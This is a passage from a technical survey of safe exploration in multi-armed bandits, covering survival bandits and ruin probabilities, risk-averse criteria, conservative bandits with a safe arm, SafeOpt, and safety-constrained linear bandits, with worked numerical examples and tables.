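One response is to change the benchmark. Marcus Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) discusses a "Heaven&Hell example" in which a wrong first decision loses the reward of all T rounds. Hutter considers counting wrong decisions along the history that happened, which turns this loss into a single error. That is fair to a player who could not have known better, but it hides most of the harm, as the usual measure of regret for Exp3 can. Plaut and colleagues object to such benchmarks because a player in Hell then counts as successful.

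Any guarantee of low regret against the original benchmark therefore needs a further assumption. Much of the literature assumes that every error is recoverable, either because someone occasionally resets the system or because the player can reach any state from any other. Other work assumes that the player has a mentor, a safe arm with known slack, or advance knowledge of what is dangerous, or that rewards change gradually from one situation to the next. A link between arms also helps if a harmless arm provides information about a dangerous one, as the pilot plant did about the factory.

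The Heaven or Hell argument rules out guarantees that hold in every possible world. A player with a prior can still make a reasonable choice, as Pitsuwan's planner does, but the prior is an assumption, and the choice is best only on average under that prior.

### Gambler's ruin

Perotto, Bourgais and colleagues (2019), in *Open Problem: Risk of Ruin in Multiarmed Bandits*, introduced the survival bandit, which uses the budget model. They asked how to define regret when the player wants both high reward and a low chance of ruin, whether guarantees from related bandit problems still hold, and which strategy is best. Riou, Honda and Sugiyama (2022), in *The Survival Bandit Problem*, gave the first theoretical answers.

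In their version, rewards lie between −1 and 1, and play lasts for T rounds unless the budget B runs out first. They have drug trials and investing in mind. An ethics committee might set B in advance so that a drug trial stops if the treatments do too much harm. Ruin then protects later patients, whereas for an investor it is the harm itself. In both applications, B is small compared with T. If B were larger than T, ruin would be impossible and the problem would be an ordinary bandit.

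Take a single arm that pays +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 otherwise. Let x be the chance that the budget ever falls one unit below its present level. Either the next pull loses, or it wins and the budget then has to fall by two units, so

x = 0.4 + 0.6x².

The solutions are 1 and 2/3. The right one is 2/3, because the arm gains 0.2 per pull on average, so the budget may never fall below its starting level. To lose five units, the budget has to fall by one unit five times. The chance of ruin is therefore (2/3)⁵, or about 13%, with a budget of 5, and (2/3)¹⁰, or about 1.7%, with a budget of 10.

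More generally, if an arm pays −1, 0 or +1, a player who pulls only that arm is ruined with probability

(chance of −1 / chance of +1)ᴮ,

or with certainty if −1 is at least as likely as +1. Rewards of 0 delay ruin but do not change its probability in unlimited play.

In a survival bandit, mistakes are most dangerous in the early rounds, which an ordinary bandit player can use to explore. When the player with five units is ruined, it happens after 25 rounds on average, and a player who survives long enough usually has a large reserve.

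### Why regret can't be sublinear

Suppose the player has a budget of 5 and a second arm that pays +1 with probability only 0.4 and −1 otherwise. Someone who knew which arm was better would always pull it, with a 13.2% chance of ruin. If the player starts with one pull of the worse arm and then always pulls the better one, the chance of ruin is

0.6 × (2/3)⁴ + 0.4 × (2/3)⁶ = 15.4%.

Survivors earn 0.2 per round for the rest of the game, so that one mistaken pull lowers the expected reward by 0.022 × 0.2 = 0.0044 per round, or about 4,400 over a million rounds. In an ordinary bandit, the same pull would add a one-time 0.4 to the regret.

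In one of the two possible cases, a player who can't tell the arms apart starts with the worse one at least half the time. Expected regret in that case is at least 0.0022 per round, however well the player chooses afterwards. Riou and colleagues prove more generally that for every policy there are arms on which some other policy does better by an amount proportional to T.

They also give a useful approximation for sensible policies:

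expected reward ≈ chance of survival × expected reward if the budget were unlimited.

Any fixed difference in the chance of survival leads to a difference in total reward that grows linearly with the number of rounds. A good policy therefore has to avoid ruin first, and only then look for the arm with the highest mean.

### The lower bound on ruin and the EXPLOIT policies

Since no policy is best for every set of arms, Riou and colleagues look for Pareto-optimal policies. A policy is Pareto-optimal for ruin if any other policy with a lower chance of ruin on some set of arms has a higher chance on another set. Pareto-optimality for reward is defined similarly, using the average reward per round as the number of rounds T grows.

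Their lower bound applies to arms that pay −1, 0 or +1, each of which can lose. Divide the budget into shares, one per arm. For each arm, take the chance that a player who pulled only that arm would lose its share. The bound is the product of these chances:

product over arms of min(1, (chance of −1 / chance of +1)^(share of the budget)).

A policy can have a lower chance of ruin than this on some arms, but only if it has a higher one on others.

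The EXPLOIT policies match the bound exactly. Under these policies, the player may pull any arm that has not yet lost its share. Ruin happens only when every arm has lost its share, so its probability is the product above. EXPLOIT policies with the same shares therefore have the same chance of ruin, and the player can choose the order of pulls to increase reward.

With a budget of 10 and the two arms from the last example, equal shares give a ruin probability of (2/3)⁵ × 1, or 13%. A player who knew which arm was better would face a risk of only 1.7%, so not knowing raises the risk as much as losing half the budget would. Giving one arm 8 and the other 2 lowers the risk to 3.9% if the better arm gets the 8, but raises it to 44% if the better arm gets the 2. Both divisions are Pareto-optimal, and the choice between them depends on the player's prior beliefs about the arms. Equal shares are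 natural for a player with no information.

The product applies when the arms' reward probabilities are known. When they are uncertain, correlation matters. Suppose each of the two arms has a 50% chance of being the good kind and gets half of a budget of 10. The overall chance of ruin is 32% if the arms' qualities are independent, but 51% if one hidden state makes both arms good or both bad, because the shared hazard again removes the protection of having several arms.

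### Recovering the lost reward

EXPLOIT policies are good at surviving but can earn much less than they should. Riou and colleagues tested three arms with a budget of 9:

| Arm | Chance of −1 | Chance of 0 | Chance of +1 | Mean | Ruin if pulled alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 13% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.2% |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.40 | −0.20 | 100% |

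Arm 1 has the highest mean, but arm 2 is much safer. If every reward were −1 or +1, the arm with the better chance of winning would have the higher mean and also be safer, so Riou and colleagues include rewards of 0.

With three units for each arm, the chance of ruin is 0.8³ × 0.5³ × 1, or 6.4%. EXPLOIT-UCB applies the UCB rule to the arms that still have units left. But arm 1 loses all three of its units with probability 0.8³, or 51%, and the player then never pulls it again. In the long run, expected reward is about 0.071 per round, compared with 0.094 for a player with the same chance of survival who always found the best arm.

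EXPLOIT-UCB-DOUBLE removes most of this loss by giving arms another chance once the player can afford it. The policy has a parameter n and works as follows:

1. Follow EXPLOIT-UCB until the budget exceeds nB².
2. Treat nB² as a new starting budget, divide it equally among all the arms, including those dropped earlier, and start EXPLOIT-UCB again.
3. Do the same with 2nB², 3nB² and so on, each time the budget passes the next multiple.

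The restarts add at most pⁿᴮ/(1 − pⁿᴮ) to the chance of ruin, where p is that chance under EXPLOIT. In the three-arm example, this bound is less than one in ten billion even with n = 1. Riou and colleagues prove that if n grows slowly with the horizon T, as ln T does, the average reward of surviving players approaches the highest mean and the policy is Pareto-optimal for reward. With a fixed n, it falls short by at most a very small amount.

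They ran each policy 200 times for up to 20,000 rounds:

| Policy | Runs that ended in ruin |
|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 30% |
| UCB | 10% |
| EXPLOIT-UCB | 5.5% |
| EXPLOIT-UCB-DOUBLE, n = 1 | 8% |
| EXPLOIT-UCB-DOUBLE, n = 10 | 4.5% |
| EXPLOIT-UCB-DOUBLE, n = 100 | 7.5% |

The theory predicts a ruin rate of about 6.4% for each of the last four policies, and the differences between them are no larger than chance would produce in 200 runs. Thompson sampling's rate is clearly too high to be due to chance. EXPLOIT-UCB-DOUBLE with n = 10 (about ln T) had the lowest regret. EXPLOIT-UCB seldom ended in ruin, but its regret was similar to Thompson sampling's because it often stayed with an inferior arm.

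The exact result requires the player to know T. In the example, a player who knew the arms would pull arm 2 until the budget was comfortably large, then switch to arm 1. The best time to switch depends on how many rounds remain. Riou and colleagues conjecture that no policy can be Pareto-optimal for reward without using T.

Their results are also weaker when rewards can be fractions. The last pull may then take the budget below zero by an unknown amount, and the lower bound they prove uses B + 1 in place of B. They conjecture that EXPLOIT-UCB-DOUBLE remains Pareto-optimal in this case.

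A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy matches it everywhere and beats it somewhere, but it can still have a high chance of ruin. A later paper, *Survival Multiarmed Bandits with Bootstrapping Methods* (2024), instead maximizes expected reward minus a penalty proportional to the chance of ruin, so the player must decide how much survival is worth. For a robot, the budget might be its initial supply of energy.

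Riou and colleagues also explain why the existing theory of bandits with budgets does not settle the problem. In most of that work, each pull uses up resources on average, so the budget is sure to run out and the player tries to collect as much reward as possible first, whereas a survival bandit player hopes the budget will grow. Some work allows pulls that replenish resources, but it assumes there is an arm that does so without risk, and a survival bandit player may have no such arm.

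### Risk-averse criteria

Another approach is to judge arms by more than their mean reward. Sani, Lazaric and Munos (2013), in *Risk-Aversion in Multi-armed Bandits*, use the mean–variance criterion, which scores an arm by

variance − ρ × mean,

with lower scores being better. The number ρ sets how much the player values a high mean. When ρ is 0 only the variance counts, and as ρ grows the problem approaches the ordinary bandit.

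Other criteria measure the worst outcomes. The 95% value at risk is the loss at which the worst 5% of outcomes begin, and the conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss within that 5%. Tan, Prashanth and Jagannathan explain in *A Survey of Risk-Aware Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022) that financial users prefer CVaR because value at risk can make a diversified portfolio look riskier than its parts.

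Sani and colleagues' rule, MV-LCB, is UCB with mean–variance scores in place of average rewards. Since low scores are better, the player subtracts the bonus and pulls the arm with the lowest index. Regret is the score of the player's whole sequence of rewards minus the score of the best arm. When one arm is clearly best, regret shrinks as (ln n)²/n over n rounds.

In the worst case, MV-LCB's regret per round does not shrink, because switching between arms adds variance. Suppose one arm always gives a reward of 0, another always gives 1, and the player cares only about variance. Each arm has zero variance, so MV-LCB ranks them equally and pulls them equally often. The resulting rewards have a variance of 1/4, however long play lasts. Sani and colleagues call this added variance exploration risk.

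Tan and colleagues define regret differently, by adding up the difference in risk between the arm pulled and the best arm in each round. They give a similar rule, Risk-LCB, and show that its regret grows only as ln n for any Lipschitz risk measure, including CVaR. A risk measure is Lipschitz if small changes in an arm's reward distribution can't change its measured risk by much.

The constants in that bound are very large. Even when the noise and Lipschitz constants are both 1, the bound for two arms with a gap of 0.2 exceeds the largest possible regret until about 54 million rounds. For CVaR at level 95%, the Lipschitz constant is 20, which weakens the bound further. Tan and colleagues expect better proofs to reduce the constants. They also report that versions of Thompson sampling for CVaR achieve the best possible long-run regret when rewards are bounded. For rewards with frequent extreme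 values, *Pareto Optimal Risk-Agnostic Distributional Bandits with Heavy-Tail Rewards* derives lower bounds that depend on the gaps and gives a rule that matches them in the long run.

### Why low risk per pull does not prevent ruin

A steady loss has little spread and no bad tail, but it makes ruin certain. Suppose one arm pays +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 otherwise, while another loses exactly 0.1 every time. With ρ = 1, the first has a mean–variance score of 0.96 − 0.2 = 0.76 and the second a score of 0.1, so the steady loss ranks better because lower scores are preferred. It also ranks better on CVaR at level 95%, which is a loss of 1 for the first arm and 0.1 for the second. But with a budget of 5, the steady loss exhausts the budget after 50 pulls, while the other arm has an 87% chance of never exhausting it.

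CVaR may also fail to distinguish arms that differ greatly in their danger. In the three-arm experiment above, every arm yields −1 at least 5% of the time, so CVaR at level 95% is a loss of 1 for all of them. Pulled alone, however, the arms have ruin probabilities of 13%, 0.2% and 100%. The ratio of an arm's wins to its losses determines survival in that example, and neither criterion measures it.

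Ruin also depends on the order of the rewards. Five losses followed by 95 gains have the same mean, variance and CVaR as the same 100 rewards in any other order, but a player who starts with a budget of 5 never reaches the gains.

Finding the best arm can be dangerous even with a criterion that ranks the arms correctly. Risk-LCB pulls every arm once before it can estimate any risk, and both it and MV-LCB favour arms with little data, as UCB does. A few bad pulls barely affect regret over a long game, but five pulls of an arm that loses with probability 0.6 have an 8% chance of using up a budget of 5, which ends the game before the player can use the results.

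## Exploring only what a safe arm's earnings can cover

A player with a safe arm can earn the cost of a risky pull before making it. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a web company that wants to test new page designs but can't afford to fall more than 10% behind its current revenue at any time. In their model, which they call a conservative bandit, the safe arm has mean reward μ₀, and the player chooses a fraction α. After every round t, the player must have

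total reward so far ≥ (1 − α) × μ₀ × t.

The player's allowance is the amount by which the total exceeds this requirement. Each pull of the safe arm adds αμ₀ to the allowance.

Suppose the safe arm always pays 0.5 and α is 0.1. The requirement rises by 0.45 per round, so each safe pull adds 0.05 to the allowance. Trying an arm that might pay 0 could use up 0.45, so the player needs nine safe rounds first. If the trial does pay 0, the total after ten rounds is 4.5, exactly the required amount, and the player has to build up the allowance again. If it pays 1, the allowance is 1, which covers two more trials even if both pay 0.

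### Conservative UCB

Wu and colleagues apply the requirement to the mean rewards of the arms pulled, which leaves out luck. The player doesn't know these means and uses cautious estimates instead. Under their rule, Conservative UCB, the player takes four steps in each round t:

1. Compute upper and lower confidence limits for every arm's mean, replacing any lower limit below 0 with 0.
2. Find the arm with the highest upper limit, as under UCB.
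3. Add up the lower limits of the arms pulled so far, counting each arm once per pull, and add the lower limit of the arm from step 2.
4. If this pessimistic total is at least (1 − α)μ₀t, pull the arm from step 2. Otherwise pull the safe arm.

The player revalues all past pulls in every round. As evidence for a good arm accumulates, its earlier pulls count for more and the allowance grows. The requirement holds in every round with probability at least 1 − δ, where the player chooses the risk of error δ in advance.

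Suppose the only other arm has a mean of 0.6, the noise has variance 1, and δ is 1 in 10,000. Both arms have means above 0.45, so no sequence of pulls could break the requirement, but the player doesn't know this. With the simplest confidence limits that Wu and colleagues propose, the new arm's lower limit stays at 0 for about 130 pulls, even if its observed average is 0.6 throughout. Calculated from this lower limit, the arm's shortfall against the requirement peaks at about 96, after roughly 790 pulls. Covering that shortfall takes about 1,930 safe pulls, each with a regret of 0.1. After that, the player doesn't need the safe arm.

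### What caution costs

With K untried arms, Wu and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the regret after n rounds is at most

sum over inferior untried arms of (4L/Δᵢ + Δᵢ)
+ 2(K + 1)Δ₀/(αμ₀)
+ (6L/(αμ₀)) × sum over untried arms of Δ₀/max(Δᵢ, Δ₀ − Δᵢ).

Here Δ₀ is the safe arm's gap and L is a term of order ln(nK/δ). The first line is the usual regret of UCB, and the other two are the regret added by caution. In the worst case, the whole bound is of order √(nKL) + KL/(αμ₀). The bound is loose, since in the two-arm example it is about 12,000 for a million rounds, while the safe pulls add about 193 to the regret.

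A simpler plan is to pull only the safe arm until the allowance could cover the worst regret of the whole game, then switch to ordinary UCB. Wu and colleagues show that this multiplies the worst-case regret bound by about 1/(αμ₀), which is 20 in the example, whereas Conservative UCB only adds a term. In their simulations with α = 0.1, a safe arm worth 0.5, one arm worth 0.6 and three worth 0.4, Conservative UCB eventually did nearly as well as UCB.

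Some extra cost is unavoidable. Wu and colleagues prove that for any rule that meets the requirement on average, there are mean rewards for which its expected regret is at least the larger of

K/(51.5αμ₀) and √(Kn)/7.2.

This holds even if the player has to meet the requirement only in the last round. However, according to *A Reduction-Based Framework for Conservative Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2021), the result needs Δ₀ to be at least 9αμ₀, which in the example means a best arm worth 0.95 or more. When the safe arm is closer in value to the best arm, caution can add less regret.

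Yang and colleagues find the cost with a short calculation. Suppose an ordinary bandit rule has regret of at most C√m after m exploratory pulls, where C² is about K, ignoring logarithms. The best arm's mean exceeds the required reward per round by αμ₀ + Δ₀. The exploratory pulls therefore fall short of the requirement by at most

C√m − (αμ₀ + Δ₀)m.

This rises at first and then falls, with a peak of C²/(4(αμ₀ + Δ₀)). Dividing the peak by αμ₀ gives the number of safe pulls needed to cover it, and each of those adds Δ₀ to the regret. Total regret is therefore of order

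√(Kn) + KΔ₀/(αμ₀(αμ₀ + Δ₀)).

The second term does not grow with the horizon, because good exploratory pulls eventually earn back the reward lost to exploring. Yang and colleagues prove a matching lower bound, up to logarithmic factors. In the example, K is multiplied by 18 if the best arm is worth 0.95, by about 13 if it is worth 0.6, and by about 3 if it is worth 0.51.

The calculation also shows that the simpler plan does work for a player who knows Δ₀. The player can save just enough to cover the peak, then run an ordinary rule for the rest of the game with regret of the best possible order.

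### Arms that share unknown weights

*Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) extends the method to a structured bandit. Each arm has d known features, such as properties of an advertisement and of the person who will see it, and its mean reward is a weighted sum of these features. The weights are unknown but the same for all arms, so exploring one arm can provide information about many others. The available arms and their features can change from round to round.

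The player keeps a set of plausible weights and picks the arm with the highest reward under any of them. Before pulling it, the player finds the weights in the set that give the lowest combined reward for this pull and all earlier exploratory pulls. If the total would still meet the requirement under those weights, the player pulls the arm. Otherwise, the player follows the existing policy.

Kazerouni and colleagues prove that the player falls back on the existing policy only a limited number of times, however long the game lasts. Ignoring logarithms, the cost of caution is of order

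d²Δ₀/(αμ₀(αμ₀ + Δ₀)),

if the existing policy has the same gap and mean reward in every round. The number of arms does not appear. Yang and colleagues prove that no rule can improve on this order in the worst case. In a simulation with 100 arms and four features, the rule met the requirement throughout the first 1,000 rounds. Ordinary linear UCB broke it in many of them, especially when α was small.

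### Spending the allowance sooner

Much of the extra regret comes from pessimistic estimates. In *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*, Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) simulated a player who could check the requirement exactly, and this player's regret was almost the same as UCB's. They therefore make two changes to the linear rule. First, the player estimates past earnings from the rewards received, minus a margin for luck, which avoids an error that grows with the number of features. Second, if the most promising arm is too risky, the player looks for the next most promising arm that the allowance covers, and plays the safe arm only if there is none. Their regret bound is no better than the earlier one, but regret in their experiments was lower.

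In another version of the problem, a manager checks the total only at set times. Less frequent checks reduce the reward lost to caution, but the player can fall below the required total between checks.

*A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (Du, Wang and Huang, 2020) guarantees the rewards the player actually receives, with certainty. It assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the safe arm's reward is constant and known, or stays within a known range. The player explores whenever the total reward would meet the requirement even if the next reward were 0, which is the nine-round rule from the example. In the paper's experiments, the player uses the safe arm less than under the earlier rules despite the stronger guarantee, because actual rewards are usually higher than lower confidence limits. The expected reward lost to caution again stays bounded as the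 horizon grows.

Caution can still increase regret noticeably in practice. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (2026) applies the requirement to a problem where the player learns only which of two options someone prefers. In one experiment, an unconstrained rule fell below the required level for about the first 190 rounds. The conservative version never fell below it, but had 2.69 times the regret.

A percentage requirement also lets the loss grow forever. With α = 0.1 and a safe arm worth 0.5, a player may be 50,000 behind after a million rounds. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) gives a method that limits the expected loss relative to an existing policy to order ln n, even when an opponent sets the rewards. Its regret against the best fixed choice is of order √n, ignoring logarithmic factors. The method needs the existing policy to use every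 arm some of the time, so that the player learns about all of them by following it. A policy that always plays a single safe arm doesn't meet this condition. Hu and colleagues prove that without such coverage, keeping the loss logarithmic can force regret of order n/ln n or more.

### Why losses need a limit and the safe arm needs slack

If the worst possible payoff of a trial is −M, the player needs at least

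((1 − α)μ₀ + M)/(αμ₀)

safe rounds before the first trial. With a safe arm worth 0.5, this gives:

| Worst payoff of the trial | Safe rounds needed, α = 0.1 | Safe rounds needed, α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 99 |
| −1 | 29 | 299 |
| −100 | 2,009 | 20,099 |
| No lower limit | Never enough | Never enough |

Conservative UCB avoids unbounded losses by assuming that every mean reward is at least 0. Without that assumption, an untried arm's mean reward would have no lower limit, so the player could never pull it.

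A requirement on mean rewards does not limit single losses. Suppose an arm usually gives a reward of 0.7 but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving −100. Its mean is about 0.6, so pulling it in every round satisfies the requirement, although the player should expect ten losses of 100 in 10,000 rounds. Wu and colleagues' theorem excludes this arm by assuming that noise is small, but someone facing an unknown danger may have no reason to assume that. A requirement on rewards received would make the player first accumulate enough reward to cover a loss of 100, but only if the player knew such a loss was possible.

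The safe arm must also earn more than the requirement. If α is 0, the safe arm adds nothing to the allowance, and the player can never risk a pull that might yield less than μ₀. The same is true if the safe arm yields 0, as abstaining does. If it yields −0.5, a 90% requirement is −0.45 per round, which the safe arm itself fails to meet. The method therefore depends on where zero is on the reward scale, unlike ordinary regret, which stays the same if every reward rises by the same amount.

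The player doesn't need to know the slack exactly. Wu and colleagues show that estimating μ₀ during play leaves the order of the regret bound unchanged. Kazerouni and colleagues show the same for linear rewards, but their player starts with a known positive lower limit on what the existing policy earns. Liaw and Plaut observe that methods with a safe fallback generally assume that the harm per round is bounded and the slack is known. They also note that the regret bounds of these methods are typically inversely proportional to the slack.

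In some bandit problems, the player cannot pull the baseline it has to beat. In *SHPRR* (2026), the player searches for the best arm with a fixed budget for the total shortfall against such a baseline. Because the baseline is unavailable, only rewards from the new arms can restore the budget.

### Revenue and patients

A requirement on the total permits very bad rounds. After 9,000 safe rounds in the example, the player can make 1,000 pulls in a row that all pay 0 and still meet the requirement. If the player finds an arm that pays 0.8 and pulls it 10,000 times, the allowance grows by 3,500, and the requirement would then permit losing that much in a single round.

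This rule can be reasonable for a company, because money earned in March can pay for a failed experiment in April. It keeps the company solvent if the company has set α correctly. But if each round is a patient, the same rule would allow a doctor to give 1,000 people a useless treatment because 9,000 others had received a good one. Past earnings also don't help if a loss rules out any further rounds.

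In *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits* (2019), Khezeli and Bitar make the medical objection and require each round's expected reward to stay above a threshold with high probability. In their simulation, which set the threshold at 80% of the safe arm's reward, Kazerouni and colleagues' rule fell below the threshold early on. *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2020) and *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) also apply the requirement to every round, so a player can't use past earnings to justify a pull expected to do harm.

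## Showing that an untried arm is safe before pulling it

When every round has to be safe, reward from earlier rounds can't offset a risky pull, so the player needs evidence that an arm is safe before trying it. Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett (2024), in *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints*, point out that no player can get this evidence if the arms are unrelated, because the only way to learn about an arm is then to pull it. Correlated arms can make safe exploration possible. A doctor whose patients tolerate 10 mg of a drug has some reason to expect they will tolerate 11 mg, and results at 11 mg can then justify trying 12 mg.

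### Certifying the neighbours of a safe arm

This reasoning needs a limit on how quickly rewards can fall from one arm to the next. Suppose each arm is a point x, such as a dose, with mean reward f(x). The reward is Lipschitz with constant L if, for any two arms x and y,

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L × (distance between x and y).

Call an arm safe if its mean reward is at least a threshold h. A player who knows f(x) can certify arm y, meaning prove it safe without pulling it, if

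f(x) − L × (distance between x and y) ≥ h.

Suppose the arms lie along a line, with h = 0 and L = 1, and the player knows that f(0) is at least 0.5. Every arm within 0.5 of 0 must then have a mean of at least 0, so the player can safely pull the arm at 0.5. If that arm's mean is 0.8, the player can certify that every arm up to 1.3 is safe. If its mean is 0, the player has no proof that any arm further out is safe.

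Noise slows this down because the player knows f(x) only to within an error ε. With noise of variance 1, it takes about 400 pulls of one arm to get ε down to 0.1 with 95% confidence. The error also limits how far the player can go. Suppose f falls steadily from 0.5 at 0 to 0 at 1. Without noise, the player could advance to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875, and so on towards 1. With an error of 0.1, the player never gets past 0.8, where f(x) is no larger than the error.

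### SafeOpt

In *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) turned this idea into an algorithm called SafeOpt. The aim is to find a very good arm without ever pulling an unsafe one, and regret during the search doesn't count.

The player models f as a draw from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions under which the values at any set of points are jointly normal. A function called the kernel sets the correlation between the values at two points, which is usually stronger when the points are closer. After some pulls, the model gives every arm an estimated mean m(x) and a standard deviation σ(x), which is small near arms the player has pulled often.

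The player starts with at least one arm known to be safe. Each round then has five steps:

1. For every arm, compute the interval m(x) ± √β σ(x), where β sets the level of caution. Keep only the part that overlaps with the arm's earlier intervals, so that the limits never loosen.
2. Certify every arm that the Lipschitz rule proves safe, using the lower limits of the arms certified so far.
3. List the certified arms that might be the best, which are those whose upper limit is at least the highest lower limit of any certified arm.
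4. List the certified arms that might expand the safe set. An arm is on this list if a mean equal to its upper limit would certify at least one new arm.
5. Pull whichever arm on either list has the widest interval.

Suppose the arms are at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, again with h = 0 and L = 1. The player has certified the first three, with intervals of 0.5 to 0.6, 0.4 to 0.9 and 0.2 to 1.0. Any of these three might be the best. Pulling the arm at 0.25 or 0.5 might certify the arm at 0.75, but pulling the arm at 0 can't, because even a mean of 0.6 there would certify only arms at positions up to 0.6. The player pulls the arm at 0.5, which has the widest interval. As soon as its lower limit reaches 0.25, the arm at 0.75 joins the safe set.

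The list of possible expanders matters because an algorithm may have to pull mediocre arms before it can certify better ones as safe. Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a simpler rule that pulls the certified arm with the highest upper limit. On 100 random functions, with 100 starting points for each, the simpler rule did worse on average. It sometimes left low-reward arms at the edge of the safe set unpulled and got stuck at a local peak.

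### What SafeOpt guarantees

Sui and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every pull is safe and the player eventually identifies an arm within ε of the best one reachable. The number of rounds this takes grows with the number of reachable arms and with 1/ε². The theorem requires a safe starting set, a known Lipschitz constant, a known limit on the noise, and a known limit B on the squared norm of f in the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). This norm measures how sharply f varies relative to the kernel.

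The proof also uses very wide intervals. It sets

β = 2B + 300γ ln³(t/δ),

where γ measures how much t observations could reveal about f. With γ = 5, δ = 0.1 and t = 100, √β is at least 700, so each interval extends 700 standard deviations either side of the estimate. With noise of variance 1, the player would need well over two million pulls of a single arm to narrow its interval to ±0.5. Later analyses allow much narrower intervals, but they still depend on a limit on the norm.

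Even with perfect knowledge of every certified arm, the player may never find the best one. Suppose f is positive up to 1, negative between 1 and 1.2, and then rises to a high peak. The player can't certify any arm beyond the dip, because the same calculation would also certify the closer, unsafe arms in the dip. Sui and colleagues therefore compare SafeOpt with the best arm reachable by safe steps from the starting set, since no safe method with the same information could do better than that. With two or more dimensions there may be a safe way round the dip, and a second starting point on the far side also solves the problem.

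Sui and colleagues tested SafeOpt on film ratings and on measurements of muscle activity in electrically stimulated rats with spinal cord injuries. In the film test, a recommendation was unsafe if the user rated it below the average of all ratings. For a user who liked *Return of the Jedi*, an ordinary bandit rule's fourth recommendation, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, was unsafe, while SafeOpt's first four were all safe. Across users, SafeOpt very rarely made unsafe recommendations. In the rat data, it safely explored a large part of the reachable set.

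*Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) applies SafeOpt to drones, starting from controller settings known to be safe. StageOpt, a successor to SafeOpt, first expands the safe set and then looks for the best arm inside it. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018) reports that StageOpt does better than SafeOpt in experiments.

### Linear bandits with a safety limit in every round

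In linear bandits like Kazerouni and colleagues', the player can learn about every arm, including distant ones, from a few pulls. In *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints*, Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2019) study a player who wants to minimize a loss while keeping harm below a limit c in every round. An arm is a vector x, its expected loss is μ·x, and its harm is μ·Bx. The player knows the matrix B but not the weights μ, and observes only the loss.

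The player needs a first set of safe arms before any data arrive. Amani and colleagues get one by assuming a known limit S on the length of μ. Any arm x is then safe, whatever the weights, if the length of Bx is at most c/S. With c = 0.2 and S = 1, for example, the player can start with all arms for which Bx has length at most 0.2.

Under their rule, Safe-LUCB, the player first pulls random arms from this small set for T′ rounds to estimate the weights. After that, the player considers only arms that would be safe under every plausible set of weights, and picks the one with the lowest loss under the most favourable plausible set.

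After T′ exploratory rounds, the error in the weights is of order 1/√T′. If the best safe arm lies exactly on the limit, the player has to stay about that far inside it and loses a similar amount in every later round. Total regret over T rounds is then of order

T′ + T/√T′,

which is lowest when T′ is about T^(2/3), giving regret of order T^(2/3). If the best safe arm is inside the limit by a known margin, an exploration phase of order ln T is long enough to certify it, and regret falls to order √T. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 1,000 instead of 10,000 over a million rounds.

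Pacchiano and colleagues remove the separate exploration phase. In their model, reward and harm have separate weights, the player observes noisy values of both reward and harm, and one arm is known to be safe. Let r₀ be the safe arm's reward, c₀ its harm and τ the limit on harm, so that the safe arm's slack is τ − c₀. The player must also be able to choose any blend of the safe arm and another arm, as when a doctor gives a fraction of a full dose.

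Suppose the slack is 0.1 and the most pessimistic estimate puts the best arm's harm 0.4 above the limit. Moving all the way from the safe arm to the best one could then add 0.5 to the harm. The slack covers a fifth of that, so the player can go only a fifth of the way. Each pull improves the estimates and allows a longer step. The player also exaggerates the possible rewards of uncertain arms, by more when the slack is small, to keep exploring towards the best arm before it is certified safe.

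With d features and rewards between 0 and 1, regret is of order

(1 + (1 − r₀)/(τ − c₀)) × d√T,

ignoring logarithms. If r₀ is 0.5, the factor in front of d√T is 6 with a slack of 0.1 and 51 with a slack of 0.01. Some of this dependence is unavoidable. Pacchiano and colleagues prove that for any rule there is a problem on which regret is at least

(1 − r₀)/(21(τ − c₀)²),

provided the horizon is long enough. With a slack of 0.01 this is about 238, and it applies from about 220,000 rounds if d is small. If the slack shrinks like 1/√T, worst-case regret becomes linear. Nobody has yet shown whether the square in the lower bound is the true rate. The player doesn't have to know r₀ and c₀ in advance, but estimating them takes extra pulls of the safe arm, and more of them when the slack is small.

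Moradipari, Amani and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Linear Thompson Sampling with Side Information*, use Thompson sampling instead of optimistic estimates. Their regret bound grows faster with the number of features, but they argue that the random choices expand the safe set faster. In simulations by Pacchiano and colleagues, however, the optimistic rule had lower regret.

*Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling* (Gangrade and Saligrama, 2025) reduces the computation needed in each round, which was a serious obstacle for several earlier rules. It also covers players who know no safe arm. These players can't rule out violations, so they try to keep the total violation small. The total is the sum of the amounts by which unsafe rounds exceed the limit, and safe rounds can't offset it. For these players, either regret or total violation must grow at least like √T.

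| Method | What the player needs | Regret, ignoring logarithms | Total violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amani and colleagues | Limit on the weights, known margin at the best arm | √T | None |
| Amani and colleagues | Limit on the weights only | T^(2/3) | None |
| Khezeli and Bitar | One safe arm | √T | None |
| Pacchiano and colleagues | One safe arm with slack, blends | (1 + (1 − r₀)/slack) × d√T | None |
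| Gangrade and Saligrama | One safe arm with slack | (1 + safe arm's gap/slack) × d^(3/2)√T | None |
| Gangrade and Saligrama | At least one safe arm exists | d^(3/2)√T | d^(3/2)√T |

"None" means no violation with high probability, and only if the assumptions hold.

### A limit on average harm or on each outcome

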